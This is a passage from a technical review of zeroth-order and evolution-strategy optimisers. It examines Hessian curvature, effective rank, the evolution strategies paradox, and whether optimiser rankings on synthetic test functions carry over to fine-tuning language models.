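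Their evidence for the assumption came partly from earlier measurements of smaller networks and, according to *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), partly from the rapid convergence of zeroth-order fine-tuning. Using that convergence as evidence is circular if the assumption is supposed to explain it. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) calls the evidence indirect, and adds that the effective rank takes so much computation to calculate that the assumption offers little help in choosing a method.

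The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, but a program can multiply it by a vector without forming it. The Lanczos method starts from a random vector, computes m of these products, and uses them to find m values and weights that approximate the distribution of the eigenvalues. In networks near the end of training, these measurements usually show most eigenvalues near zero and a few that are much larger. *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* (2026), for example, reports a distribution heavily concentrated at zero for a modified ResNet-18 trained on small photographs.

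Measurements of large language models are much cruder. *HessFormer* (2025) introduced software for these measurements and applied it to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but rounding errors limited it to about ten Lanczos steps. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) also used ten steps, on OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and short passages of encyclopaedia text. It found extremely large negative eigenvalues, which mean the loss curves downwards in some directions. The paper calls the plot "only indicative" because OpenAI has not published the training data. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) went to 1,200 steps by storing every intermediate vector and repeatedly correcting the vectors to keep them perpendicular. Without the correction, accuracy deteriorated at around 100 steps regardless of numerical precision.

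Even an accurate plot with a tall spike at zero would not show that the effective rank is low. In a model with seven billion parameters, a bulk of eigenvalues averaging one millionth of the largest would look like zero on any plot but add 7,000 to the effective rank. The average would have to be below about three billionths of the largest to keep the bulk's contribution under 20, and ten Lanczos steps cannot determine whether it is.

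Some papers use "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio, (tr H)²/tr(H²), rather than the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. The two measures agree on a round bowl and nearly agree in the twenty-direction example, where they are 21 and 22. But a low value of the trace measure does not imply a low participation ratio. For one eigenvalue of 1 and a million eigenvalues of 0.001, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is 1,001, while the participation ratio is about 501,000.

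The trace alone is fairly easy to estimate, because the average rise in loss under Gaussian perturbations of radius μ is about ½μ² tr(H). In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated it this way for RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, and took values far below the number of parameters as support for the low-rank assumption. But multiplying the loss by 1,000 would multiply the trace by 1,000 without changing the effective rank, so comparing the trace with the number of parameters means little without also measuring the largest eigenvalue.

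Curvature probably differs between layers as well. *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) divides the parameters into blocks, gives each its own perturbation size and allows each its own effective rank. This is an assumption of its proof, not a measurement, and the proof ignores any curvature that links one block to another. If it holds, a block of 100 parameters with curvature 1 contributes as much to the sampling penalty as a block of a million with curvature 0.0001, and perturbing the two blocks equally would be inefficient. Within each of Quadratic, Levy and Rosenbrock, the interior coordinates are all alike near the minimum, so these functions give an optimiser almost no such differences to adapt to.

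### Do small populations imply few curved directions?

In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) hypothesised that the number of strongly curved directions does not grow in proportion to model size. They tested this indirectly, without measuring the Hessian. Using three question-answering tasks, they randomly perturbed Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, 240 times each, and estimated the expected improvement from the best of N perturbations. The improvement levelled off at about N = 30 to 40 on every task, and this point did not shift towards larger N in larger models.

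The levelling-off is weak evidence, because it would also appear on the Quadratic. For a small enough perturbation of any smooth function, the change in value is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of μ‖g‖. In any number of dimensions, the best of 10 such changes averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 averages 2.04 and the best of 50 averages 2.25. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such diminishing returns arise generally.

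The same radius, μ = 0.0003, gave improvements at every model size. If every parameter had the same curvature in all the models, the average damage from a perturbation would be 14 times as large at 7 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion. So the trace does not seem to grow that fast relative to the gradient. This result does not show how the trace is divided among directions.

Liang and colleagues also noticed that the training reward often rises to a peak and then falls if the settings stay fixed. They reproduced this on a quadratic with 16 directions of curvature 1 and 112 of curvature 0.05, adding noise of constant size to every step. The steep directions improve quickly, and then noise slowly accumulates in the flat ones. On a function with equal curvatures, such as the Quadratic, the expected loss moves steadily towards its final level, so the effect could not have appeared there.

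The model also implies a limit to how much flat directions help. Noise of constant size spreads further in a flat direction before curvature stops it. For evolution strategies on a quadratic, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) derives a final variance roughly proportional to 1/λ in a direction with curvature λ. The loss in that direction is ½λ times the variance, so λ cancels, and every direction with any upward curvature eventually adds about the same loss. Because flatness only delays this loss, a low effective rank protects a short fine-tuning run better than a long one.

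### The evolution strategies paradox

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained models that kept improving although every perturbed copy was worse than the unperturbed model. This is a more direct problem for the idea that evolution strategies succeed by finding good perturbations.

Their main experiments fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, an arithmetic game. Each run had 500 steps, with 30 directions per step, a smoothing radius of 0.001 and the same 800 problems every time. The method converts each perturbed model's reward to a z-score, zₖ, by subtracting the mean of the 30 rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. It then takes the step

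θ ← θ + (α/K) Σ zₖuₖ

with α = 0.0005. At the start, a sizeable share of the perturbed models beat the parent. Partway through, the share fell to zero or close to it, and the parent went on improving. The same happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with a 60,000-parameter image network trained from random weights with 16 directions per step. Using more problems per step made the effect stronger.

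#### Signal and noise

The explanation follows from the difference between the length of a perturbation and the length of a step. Let Q be the Hessian with its sign reversed, because the reward goes up where a loss would go down. Perturbing the parent lowers the reward by ½μ² tr(Q) on average. Dailey and colleagues derive the expected gain from one step as approximately

αρ‖g‖ − α² tr(Q)/(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between the rewards and the perturbations' components along the gradient. The signal, which is the step's average component along the gradient, is αρ. The noise, which is the typical length of everything perpendicular to it, is α√((d − 1)/K). Averaging more directions shrinks the noise and leaves the signal alone. With ρ = 1 and a smaller term restored, this is the general-Hessian formula above with η = α/‖g‖.

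At their settings, the curvature penalty on a perturbed model is μ²K/α² = 120 times the penalty on the updated parent. So a perturbed model can easily be worse than the parent even when the average step improves the parent.

This argument does not depend on having a neural network. On the Quadratic in 10,000 dimensions at θ = (1, …, 1), Gaussian perturbations with μ = 0.05 raise the loss by 12.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. All ten perturbed points are therefore worse than the current one in about 94 per cent of steps, and in almost all steps once the distance to the minimum has halved. Well-tuned descent with two-sided differences still lowers the loss at a steady rate.

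The paradox is also mild evidence against an extremely low effective rank. Dailey and colleagues' formula implies that, on a quadratic, the participation ratio is at least 2g², where g is the gap between the parent's reward and the average reward of the perturbed models, measured in standard deviations of the rewards. Late in the Sudoku run, the perturbed models were several standard deviations below the parent. If g is 3, the participation ratio is at least 18, so one or two curved directions would not be enough, but the ratio could still be as high as several billion.

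#### The ablations

Four further experiments tested parts of this explanation.

The researchers perturbed saved models 300 times at each of nine radii. Before fine-tuning, larger perturbations spread the rewards out but hardly changed their mean. By step 100 the mean clearly fell as the radius grew, and by step 500 it fell further. Fine-tuning had moved the model to a point where moving in most directions lowered the reward.

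They then trained with radii of 0.0001 and 0.00025. More of the perturbed models beat their parents, but training made much less progress than at 0.001. The reward is an accuracy, which jumps whenever an answer changes from right to wrong, so its graph is jagged at small scales. If ξ is the size of this roughness, then

ρ = ‖g‖/√(‖g‖² + ½μ² tr(Q²) + ξ²/μ²)

Roughness obscures the slope when the radius μ is too small, and curvature obscures it when μ is too large. The best compromise satisfies μ⁴ = 2ξ²/tr(Q²). The test functions have no such roughness, so there is no reason to use a large radius with two-sided differences on the Quadratic.

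The rewards of the same 300 directions at different radii were mostly positively correlated, even between radii at which some models beat the parent and radii at which none did. So even when every perturbed model is worse than the parent, their relative rewards still carry information about which directions do better at other radii.

Finally, they replaced the average with the best of the 30 perturbations, shortened to the length of an ordinary step. Training still improved, but more slowly. A simple calculation predicts the slowdown. On a linear reward without roughness, the best of 30 directions has an average component of 2.04 along the gradient. Shortening reduces this to 0.37α, compared with α for the weighted average. The average does better because it uses all 30 rewards, including the bad ones, which show which directions to avoid.

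#### Why 30 seemed to be enough

Dailey and colleagues also drew repeated updates from the saved models with different population sizes. The gain per step rose with population size and levelled off at about 30, although the updates kept getting shorter. At a population size of 30, an update moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit along the gradient. The model still works after this, which is good evidence that its average curvature is low.

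The levelling-off at 30 depends on the step size, however. Their experiment held α fixed, and at fixed α a larger population can only reduce the penalty α² tr(Q)/(2K), so little remains to gain once that penalty is small. If the experimenter chooses the best α for each K, their formula gives a gain of Kρ²‖g‖²/(2 tr(Q)), which is proportional to K until overshooting along the gradient becomes important. As on the Quadratic, raising K without retuning the step size hides most of the benefit. The results show that 30 directions suffice for a particular step size, but they don't show that more directions wouldn't help if the step size were retuned.

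### Population size depends on the task as well

The type of reward also affects how many directions a run needs. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts the single pair that worked for Malladi and colleagues with the roughly 30 perturbations that other researchers used when they scored each answer only as right or wrong. Malladi and colleagues used cross-entropy, which changes slightly with every change in the model's probabilities. With a right-or-wrong reward, a small perturbation may not change any answers, in which case the pair provides no signal.

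Normalisation makes very small populations perform worse. With two perturbed models, the z-scores are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so a difference of one answer counts as much as a difference of a hundred. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling* identifies this normalisation, rather than population size itself, as the cause of failure at small K.

Larger models do not always need larger populations. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, got worse late in training with populations of 8 or 16 perturbations per step but kept improving with 32 or 64. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the performance curves for 16, 32 and 64 stayed much closer together. If the models' losses had been round bowls of equal curvature, the larger models would have needed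 more perturbations per step.

Pretraining, which builds a language model from random weights, may be different. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports an experiment on a small recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time. The network had six layers of width 256, and all its weights were 8-bit integers. The experiment kept the data at 16 sequences per step and raised the population from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2 did far worse than larger ones. The best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation with plain stochastic gradient descent. The largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer.

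This agrees with the idea that a pretrained model needs adjustment in only a few directions, while an untrained one must change in many. *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* makes a similar distinction, citing evidence that weight changes in fine-tuning have low rank and that those in pretraining may not. But the experiment did not measure curvature, and integer weights add a separate difficulty because they can change only in whole units. Dailey and colleagues' image network also started from random weights, and it learned with a population of 16. The two results do not conflict, since that network was far smaller and had an easier task, but random initial weights alone do not seem to require a huge population.

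### Minibatches, matrices and unseen data

A test function returns the same value every time. Network training usually computes the loss on a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, so the objective itself changes from step to step. Let s² be the average squared distance between the gradient on one example and the gradient on all the data. With m independently chosen examples and K Gaussian directions, the variance of the estimate is

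((d + 1)/K)(‖g‖² + s²/m) + s²/m

Minibatch noise therefore misdirects the gradient and also makes it longer, which increases the noise from the sampled directions. If s²/m is nine times ‖g‖², as it may be late in training, the direction noise is ten times as large as it would be on the full data.

Liu and colleagues state that the variance scales as d/(mK). That holds while minibatch noise dominates, but if all the examples share the same K directions, a variance of (d + 1)‖g‖²/K remains even with unlimited data. With unlimited directions, a variance of s²/m remains. To separate the causes of slow progress on a network, an experimenter therefore needs exact gradients on minibatches as well as on the full data.

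Two-sided differences also rely on evaluation noise cancelling when one result is subtracted from the other. Both evaluations should use the same examples, or the difference between the examples, divided by a small μ, will swamp the slope. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that cancellation can also fail when each perturbed model writes its own new answers. The two rewards are then much less closely coupled than losses on a fixed text, so subtracting them reliably cancels the noise only at small perturbation sizes.

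A test function's parameters form a list, while most of a network's parameters form matrices. For a layer that multiplies an input x by a matrix W, the gradient from one input is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one. Optimisers can exploit this matrix structure, as EGGROLL does with its low-rank perturbations. The sum of K perturbations of rank r generally has rank Kr, up to the smaller dimension of the matrix, so only a large population produces full-rank updates. Kr exceeded that dimension in all the main experiments of *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. The code would also run if Rosenbrock's 10,000 parameters were arranged in a 100 × 100 square, but the rows and columns would have no meaning, and some neighbours in the chain would end up in different rows.

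The goal on a test function is to minimise the function itself, whereas a network's training loss matters only as a guide to performance on unseen data. Suppose the loss on unseen data is ½‖θ‖², but a limited training set shifts the minimum of the training loss to a point a at distance 10 from the origin. If plain gradient descent starts 10 from the origin in a direction perpendicular to a, training to completion leaves the loss on unseen data at 50, where it began, while stopping halfway to a reduces it to 25. The optimiser that finished would still rank above the one that stopped if they were compared by optimality gap on the training loss.

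### Many minima and the preference for flat ones

Each of the four test functions has one global minimiser. A network has many, because different weights can compute the same function. Doubling one factor in a product and halving the other, for example, changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues study the simplest case,

h(y, z) = ½(y · z − 1)²

where y and z are lists of parameters. Every pair with y · z = 1 is a global minimum, but they differ in curvature. The trace of the Hessian there is ‖y‖² + ‖z‖². With one parameter in each list, it is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼).

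Smoothing distinguishes between them. For small μ, the smoothed objective is approximately

F_μ(θ) ≈ F(θ) + ½μ² tr(H)

With μ = 0.1, the second term adds 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.08 at (4, ¼). An optimiser that follows F_μ therefore drifts along the curve of equal minima towards the flatter ones.

The added term is constant on the Quadratic, but on the Rosenbrock function it pulls the coordinates back towards zero and stalls the front. A test function has only one correct answer, so any movement away from it is an error. In a network, such movement could be an advantage if the flatter of two equally good solutions works better on new data.

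Zhang and colleagues ran the example with 100 dimensions. Gradient descent and random directions with exact slopes, which correspond to a radius of zero, both left the trace almost unchanged. A radius of 0.1 lowered the trace, and larger radii lowered it more but gave a higher loss. The effect therefore came from smoothing rather than from the small number of directions.

The difference ‖y‖² − ‖z‖² can shrink very slowly. With infinitesimal steps, it shrinks on average at the rate 2μ². At a step size of 0.01, it takes about 5,000 steps to fall by a factor of e when μ = 0.1, and 50 million when μ = 0.001. The convergence theorem also allows for slow convergence, because its bound on the number of steps grows with d⁴. The theorem assumes a convex objective, but network losses are not convex.

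Zhang and colleagues' experiments on real data gave mixed results. On two classification problems with convex losses and 10,000 parameters, zeroth-order descent reached about the same loss and test accuracy as gradient descent, with a lower Hessian trace. On RoBERTa-Large, both methods lowered the trace, but gradient descent usually lowered it further and also reached a lower loss and a higher test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient descent's large learning rate also favoured flat regions, by a different mechanism. Zeroth-order descent does tend towards flat minima in the example, but this gave it no visible advantage on RoBERTa-Large.

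The trace is also a crude measure of flatness, because it weights all curvatures equally. Suppose one minimum in 10,000 dimensions has a single curvature of 100 and 9,999 of 0.01, and another has curvature 0.03 in every direction. The traces are 200 and 300, so ordinary smoothing favours the first, despite its one very steep direction. Gong and Li (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting*, replace the average loss with

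(1/t) log(average over u of exp(tF(θ + μu)))

which gives more weight to the worst perturbations as t grows. At a minimum, the resulting penalty is −(1/2t) Σ log(1 − tμ²λᵢ). With tμ² = 0.009, the sum of the negative logarithms is 3.2 for the first minimum and 2.7 for the second, so the preference reverses. Gong and Li report that their optimiser, ZEST, generalised better than ordinary zeroth-order methods on a range of language tasks.

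## Whether rankings on test functions carry over to neural network training

The papers that introduced R-AdaZO, ZoAR, ZOSA and ZoVH all report results on both test functions and language models, which allows a direct check of whether a lead on the functions carries over.

### Fine-tuning results from the same papers

R-AdaZO gives the closest match between results on test functions and results in neural network training. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned the open language models OPT-1.3B and OPT-13B, which have 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, on SST-2, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model, and sampled one direction per step. R-AdaZO reached the same training loss as its rivals 4.29 times as fast on the smaller model and 3.75 times as fast on the larger one, compared with 2.5 to 3.75 times as fast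 on the test functions. ZO-AdaMM and ZO-RMSProp also behaved like each other in both settings.

Qiu, Xie and colleagues show ZoAR's training-loss curves on the same two models but give no speed-up figure. ZoAR beat the ordinary estimator, especially on OPT-1.3B. With R-AdaZO's update rule, reusing old function values helped in training these models, although it had made almost no difference on the test functions.

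The settings can explain this difference. On the test functions, ZoAR used ten directions per step and kept values from six steps. On the language models, it used two directions per step and kept values from 15 or 50 steps. If differences between minibatches are ignored, the variance formulas used earlier imply that reuse lengthens R-AdaZO's steps by a factor of only 1.15 on the test functions, but by 1.75 or 2.5 on the language models. Reuse would probably have helped on the Quadratic too if the experiment had used the language-model settings.

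Fu and colleagues applied ZOSA to prompt tuning, which trains a few added inputs and leaves the model unchanged. They report that it significantly outperformed existing methods on few-shot tasks such as text classification. They aimed to improve performance on new data, which the test functions cannot measure.

ZoVH's lead shrank the most. On the test functions, it was on average 22 times as fast as the ordinary estimator. Qiu, Hong and colleagues then compared it with MeZO and HiZOO on five language tasks, allowing each method 10,000 forward passes and averaging over three runs. The table shows average test scores with and without one of the tasks, WSC, in which the model decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun.

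| Optimiser | OPT-1.3B, all five | OPT-1.3B, without WSC | OPT-13B, all five | OPT-13B, without WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 70.5 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| HiZOO | 68.5 | 72.1 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ZoVH, no reuse | 72.3 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| ZoVH, with reuse | 70.3 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.6 |

ZoVH without reuse beats MeZO by less than two points on each model, and most of that lead comes from WSC, where its scores had standard deviations of 6.4 and 8.2 points. Without WSC, the lead is 0.8 points on the smaller model and 0.1 on the larger. Reusing old values, which had helped on the test functions, sped up training here but did not raise the average score. Qiu, Hong and colleagues attribute this to bias from outdated values.

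ZoVH's gains on the test functions and in network training can't be compared directly, because one is a speed-up and the other is a difference in accuracy. Still, the gain in training is likely to be smaller, because the rival on the test functions suffered from offset noise, which MeZO's two-sided differences cancel. ZoVH's three queries per step give the accuracy of two directions, while MeZO's two queries give the accuracy of one, so the averaged baseline alone should make ZoVH about 1.33 times as efficient per query. The curvature correction adds almost nothing, as on the test functions.

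### How far these results support each other

The agreement between rankings on test functions and on language models is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the R-AdaZO, ZoAR and ZoVH papers share an author, Yao Shu, and the later methods build on the earlier ones. The R-AdaZO result also covers only training loss on one language task, over three runs.

Even the size of R-AdaZO's advantage varies between these papers. Both tested it in attacks on a digit classifier, which alter an image rather than train a network. R-AdaZO needed about a fifth as many iterations as ZO-AdaMM in Shu and colleagues' experiment, which used a smoothing radius of 0.005, and more than a third as many in Qiu, Xie and colleagues' experiment, which used a radius of 0.5.

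More seriously, the same artefact could produce the gain on both the test functions and the language models. Shu and colleagues again gave every method the same learning rate on the language models, so R-AdaZO's steps were again about 4.36 times as long as ZO-AdaMM's. This ratio hardly depends on the landscape when noise dominates the estimate. If the shared learning rate is too low, longer steps help on both a round bowl and a language model. The measured gain on OPT-1.3B was 4.29, very close to the ratio of the step lengths.

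Some gains can carry over for a better reason. When sampling noise limits the step size, halving its variance permits steps twice as long on any smooth objective, so an improvement of this kind does not need the two landscapes to be similar. The benefit of removing the offset is less portable. With one-sided differences and Gaussian directions, the offset multiplies the noise variance by roughly

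1 + (μ tr(H)/(2‖g‖))²

where tr(H) is again the sum of the curvatures. For the Quadratic with μ = 0.1 this gives the factor of 26 found earlier, but on a network it could be close to 1 or far larger, depending on the radius and the curvature.

### What happens after tuning

In *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, a different group (Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether zeroth-order optimisers benefit from Adam's separate scale for each parameter. They compared plain descent (ZO-SGD) with ZO-Adam, R-AdaZO and their own optimiser, MEAZO, which divides the whole gradient estimate by a single number, a running estimate of the typical measured slope. Each method had its own learning rate, so the comparison also shows whether R-AdaZO keeps its advantage under that condition.

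They trained LoRA adapters on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 models for 10,000 steps, with one two-sided direction per step and a radius of 0.000001. For each method they searched learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1 on a coarse grid, then more finely around the best value. The tasks were summarising news articles (XSum), judging film reviews (SST-2) and answering questions about a passage (SQuAD). The table gives average test scores over three runs. The last column is ZO-Adam's best learning rate divided by R-AdaZO's.

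| Task and model | ZO-SGD | ZO-Adam | R-AdaZO | MEAZO | Ratio of best rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Llama 1B | 22.0 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 4.0 |
| XSum, Qwen 0.6B | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 4.0 |
| XSum, Qwen 8B | 27.0 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 4.0 |
| SST-2, Llama 1B | 88.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 5.0 |
| SST-2, Qwen 0.6B | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 3.3 |
| SST-2, Qwen 8B | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 6.0 |
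| SQuAD, Llama 1B | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 2.9 |
| SQuAD, Qwen 0.6B | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 5.0 |
| SQuAD, Qwen 8B | 82.7 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 5.0 |

The four methods roughly tie. R-AdaZO has no consistent advantage over ZO-Adam, and its best learning rate is smaller by a factor of 4.3 (geometric mean), close to the 4.36 needed to give the two methods steps of equal length. Tuning therefore removes the difference in step length, and without that difference R-AdaZO loses its lead. The models differ from those of Shu and colleagues, but both papers use SST-2.

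ZO-Adam scored higher than ZO-SGD in six of the nine cases, by less than a point each time. The difference on XSum with the Llama model is several times the variation between runs, so it may be real. But MEAZO shows the same gain without separate scales for separate parameters, so those scales cannot explain it. Adjusting the overall step length during training is a more likely cause.

The results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model and for an image network. Switching off the running average of gradients in ZO-Adam hardly changed its curves on XSum, which is consistent with ZO-AdaMM and ZO-RMSProp matching each other on the test functions.

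Prompt tuning is less clear-cut. Dbouk and colleagues write that ZO-Adam had a slight advantage on most of these tasks, but ZO-SGD is ahead in five of the six cases in their table of test scores. They expected separate scales to matter more here because there are fewer parameters, though there are still 20,480 or 40,960, more than in the usual synthetic benchmark.

The adaptive methods ZO-Adam and MEAZO tolerated badly chosen learning rates, particularly large ones, much better than ZO-SGD did. The reason may be the same as on the Quadratic, where plain descent diverges above twice its best step size because larger gradients produce larger steps, which produce still larger gradients. Dividing by the size of the gradient breaks this cycle. A user who cannot tune the learning rate may therefore do better with an adaptive method, even though a tuned ZO-SGD would match it.

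Dbouk and colleagues also tested FZOO, the optimiser that ZOSA builds on. FZOO divides each step by the standard deviation of the perturbed losses. They ran it once on OPT-1.3B, averaged those standard deviations over the run, and used the result to set a fixed learning rate for ZO-SGD. ZO-SGD then matched FZOO with 4.5 times fewer forward passes per minibatch. Choosing the rate this way requires a full FZOO run first, so it doesn't save computation in practice, but it shows that FZOO's advantage came mostly from step length.

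### Why Adam's separate scales disappear

On small problems, Adam-like scaling can help even with estimated gradients. Dbouk and colleagues built two quadratics, each with nine parameters in three blocks of three. The blocks have similar curvatures in the first quadratic and very different curvatures in the second. After tuning, ZO-SGD, ZO-Adam and MEAZO performed similarly on the first, but ZO-Adam and MEAZO were faster on the second when the optimiser perturbed each block separately.

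They prove that this advantage should fade in high dimensions. The argument uses the average squared estimate given earlier, which for coordinate i is ‖g‖²/K + (1 + 1/K)gᵢ². The first term is the same for every coordinate, so even if one coordinate held the entire gradient, its average square would be only K + 2 times that of any other. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so its scales can differ between coordinates by a factor of at most √(K + 2), apart from random fluctuations. That factor is 1.7 for one direction and 3.5 for ten, even if the true slopes differ by a factor of a million.

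In high dimensions the differences are normally far smaller than this limit, because each coordinate has only a tiny share of the gradient. Dbouk and colleagues tracked Adam's running averages of squared gradients on quadratics with 9 to 1,024 parameters, using ten directions to estimate each gradient. With nine parameters, the averages from estimated gradients resembled those from exact ones. As the dimension rose, the averages from estimated gradients all approached the same value, ‖g‖²/K.

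Perturbing one block at a time avoids the problem because the common term then contains only that block's gradient. Suppose two blocks have gradients of length 100 and 1. With K = 1, perturbing them separately gives common terms of 10,000 and 1, so their scales can differ a hundredfold. Perturbing them together gives both blocks a common term of 10,001.

The collapse also happens in a language model. At the end of the Llama run on XSum, with 1.7 million trained parameters, ZO-Adam's averages ranged only from 1.39 to 2.60, with a standard deviation of 5.9 per cent of the mean. Random sampling alone would produce a spread of about 5.5 per cent if every parameter had the same expected square, so the averages held almost no information about individual parameters. With exact gradients, the averages ranged from 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, with a standard deviation four times the mean.

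This result from synthetic functions does carry over, because it follows from the estimator rather than from the landscape.

The convergence theorem for MEAZO adds little to the comparison. It guarantees only that the gradient shrinks to a level that depends on minibatch noise, sampling and the radius. It also assumes bounded gradients, so it does not cover the Quadratic or Rosenbrock functions.

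A zeroth-order optimiser can still use differences between groups of a network's parameters. When Dbouk and colleagues perturbed each layer of a language model separately, MEAZO's scale was consistently larger for the earlier layers, so their steps were smaller. Perturbing the layers separately reduced the number of training steps but did not reduce the total computation, because each step required more forward passes.

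### Rankings with exact gradients

When optimisers receive exact gradients, test functions can rank them in the opposite order from neural network training. Plain gradient descent solves the Quadratic in one step, while Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 needs about 1,000 steps from (1, …, 1). On language models, Adam usually beats plain stochastic gradient descent by a wide margin. Dbouk and colleagues cite studies that attribute this advantage to large differences in gradient size between parameters. The Quadratic has no such differences at (1, …, 1).

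Comparisons among the better optimisers are harder, because the differences are small and depend on tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW (Adam with weight decay) with about ten alternatives on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately and varied the amount of training data. The fastest methods, including Muon and SOAP, all multiply gradients by matrices instead of scaling each entry separately. Their speed-up over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. Earlier papers had claimed speed-ups of up to two times, partly because their AdamW baselines were poorly tuned.

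Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) reported a different ranking in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. AdEMAMix, which adds a second and much slower running average of gradients to AdamW, was among the best in their larger runs. Batch size also affected the ranking. Methods that use only the signs of their updates, such as Lion, benefited from larger batches.

The AlgoPerf competition measures how long an optimiser takes to reach a target on several kinds of network, so the time spent on the optimiser's own calculations counts too. In the first round, a version of Shampoo won the category that allowed tuning. Shampoo multiplies each gradient matrix by matrices estimated from its rows and columns. A version of AdamW without a fixed learning-rate schedule won the category that did not allow tuning.

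Matrix-based methods can beat AdamW in all of these benchmarks, but the best optimiser differs between them. The margins are far smaller than the eightfold to 22-fold gains in the synthetic comparisons. A test that cannot control for a fourfold difference in step length is of little use for detecting a 10 per cent improvement.

Wen and colleagues also found that rankings can reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls. A quadratic with two parameters shows how. Plain gradient descent on ½(θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²) starts at (0, 10), with noise of variance 25 added to the gradient in θ₁ only. After 1,000 steps, the expected loss is 0.73 with a step size of 0.1 and 0.47 with a step size of 0.01. But most of the 0.73 comes from noise in θ₁, which disappears as the step size falls towards zero. The loss left in θ₂ is about 0.07 for the larger step size and 0.41 for the smaller one. Without noise,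 the larger step size would have had the lower loss throughout.

### Why Muon has no counterpart on a list of parameters

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all the singular values of that average to approximately 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its own axes, so Muon moves the weights about equally far along each axis.

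A gradient with rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5) has singular values 100 and 1. Adam's first step changes all four entries by the same amount, so it contains only the singular direction with value 100. Muon's step is proportional to the identity matrix, so it contains both directions equally.

A list of d parameters is a matrix with one column, whose only nonzero singular value is its length. Muon then just divides the averaged gradient by its length, which makes it the same as normalised descent. In networks, users normally apply Muon to the weight matrices of hidden layers and AdamW to the remaining parameters.

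Arranging the 10,000 parameters of the Quadratic in a 100 × 100 square would not fix this. Without the running average, each Muon step with learning rate η would lower every nonzero singular value of the parameter matrix by η. Muon would need 100/η steps to reach the minimum from an all-ones matrix, whose only nonzero singular value is 100. It would need about 20/η steps from a matrix of random standard normal entries, which is about equally far from the minimum but has a largest singular value of about 20. The function depends only on distance from the minimum, so this fivefold difference comes only from the arbitrary arrangement of the parameters.

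A more meaningful small test is to fit a matrix W to data by minimising ½‖(W − W*)X‖², where W* is the solution and the columns of X are inputs. The gradient is (W − W*)XXᵀ. As in a network layer, each column of the gradient corresponds to an input feature and each row to an output. The experimenter can also make some combinations of features much more common than others.

### Two-dimensional plots

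Introductions to optimisers often draw each optimiser's path on a contour map of the Rosenbrock or Rastrigin function. These plots show clearly what an update rule does. A reader can see plain gradient descent zigzag across a valley, or momentum carry a path past a turn.

Two-dimensional test functions are poor at ranking optimisers for neural networks. Two directions are enough to measure the whole gradient in the plane, so these functions leave out the main difficulty of zeroth-order optimisation. They also have no minibatch noise or weight matrices. A single starting point can also decide the result, especially on Rastrigin, where a slightly different path may end in a different local minimum.

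Tuning the learning rate can make rankings on test functions more arbitrary. On the two-parameter Quadratic, an optimiser that moves every coordinate by a fixed amount reaches the minimum from (1, 1) in one step if that amount is 1. From (1, 0.5), the same setting leads to (0, −0.5), and the second coordinate then alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 for ever. A search over learning rates from a single starting point therefore partly selects for settings that happen to suit that point.

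Nikolay Novik's torch-optimizer, a collection of optimisers for PyTorch, includes plots of each optimiser's run on the Rosenbrock and Rastrigin functions. Each run takes 501 steps at the best learning rate found in a search. Novik warns against choosing an optimiser from these plots and recommends trying candidates on the actual problem.

### Tests between a formula and a full-size network

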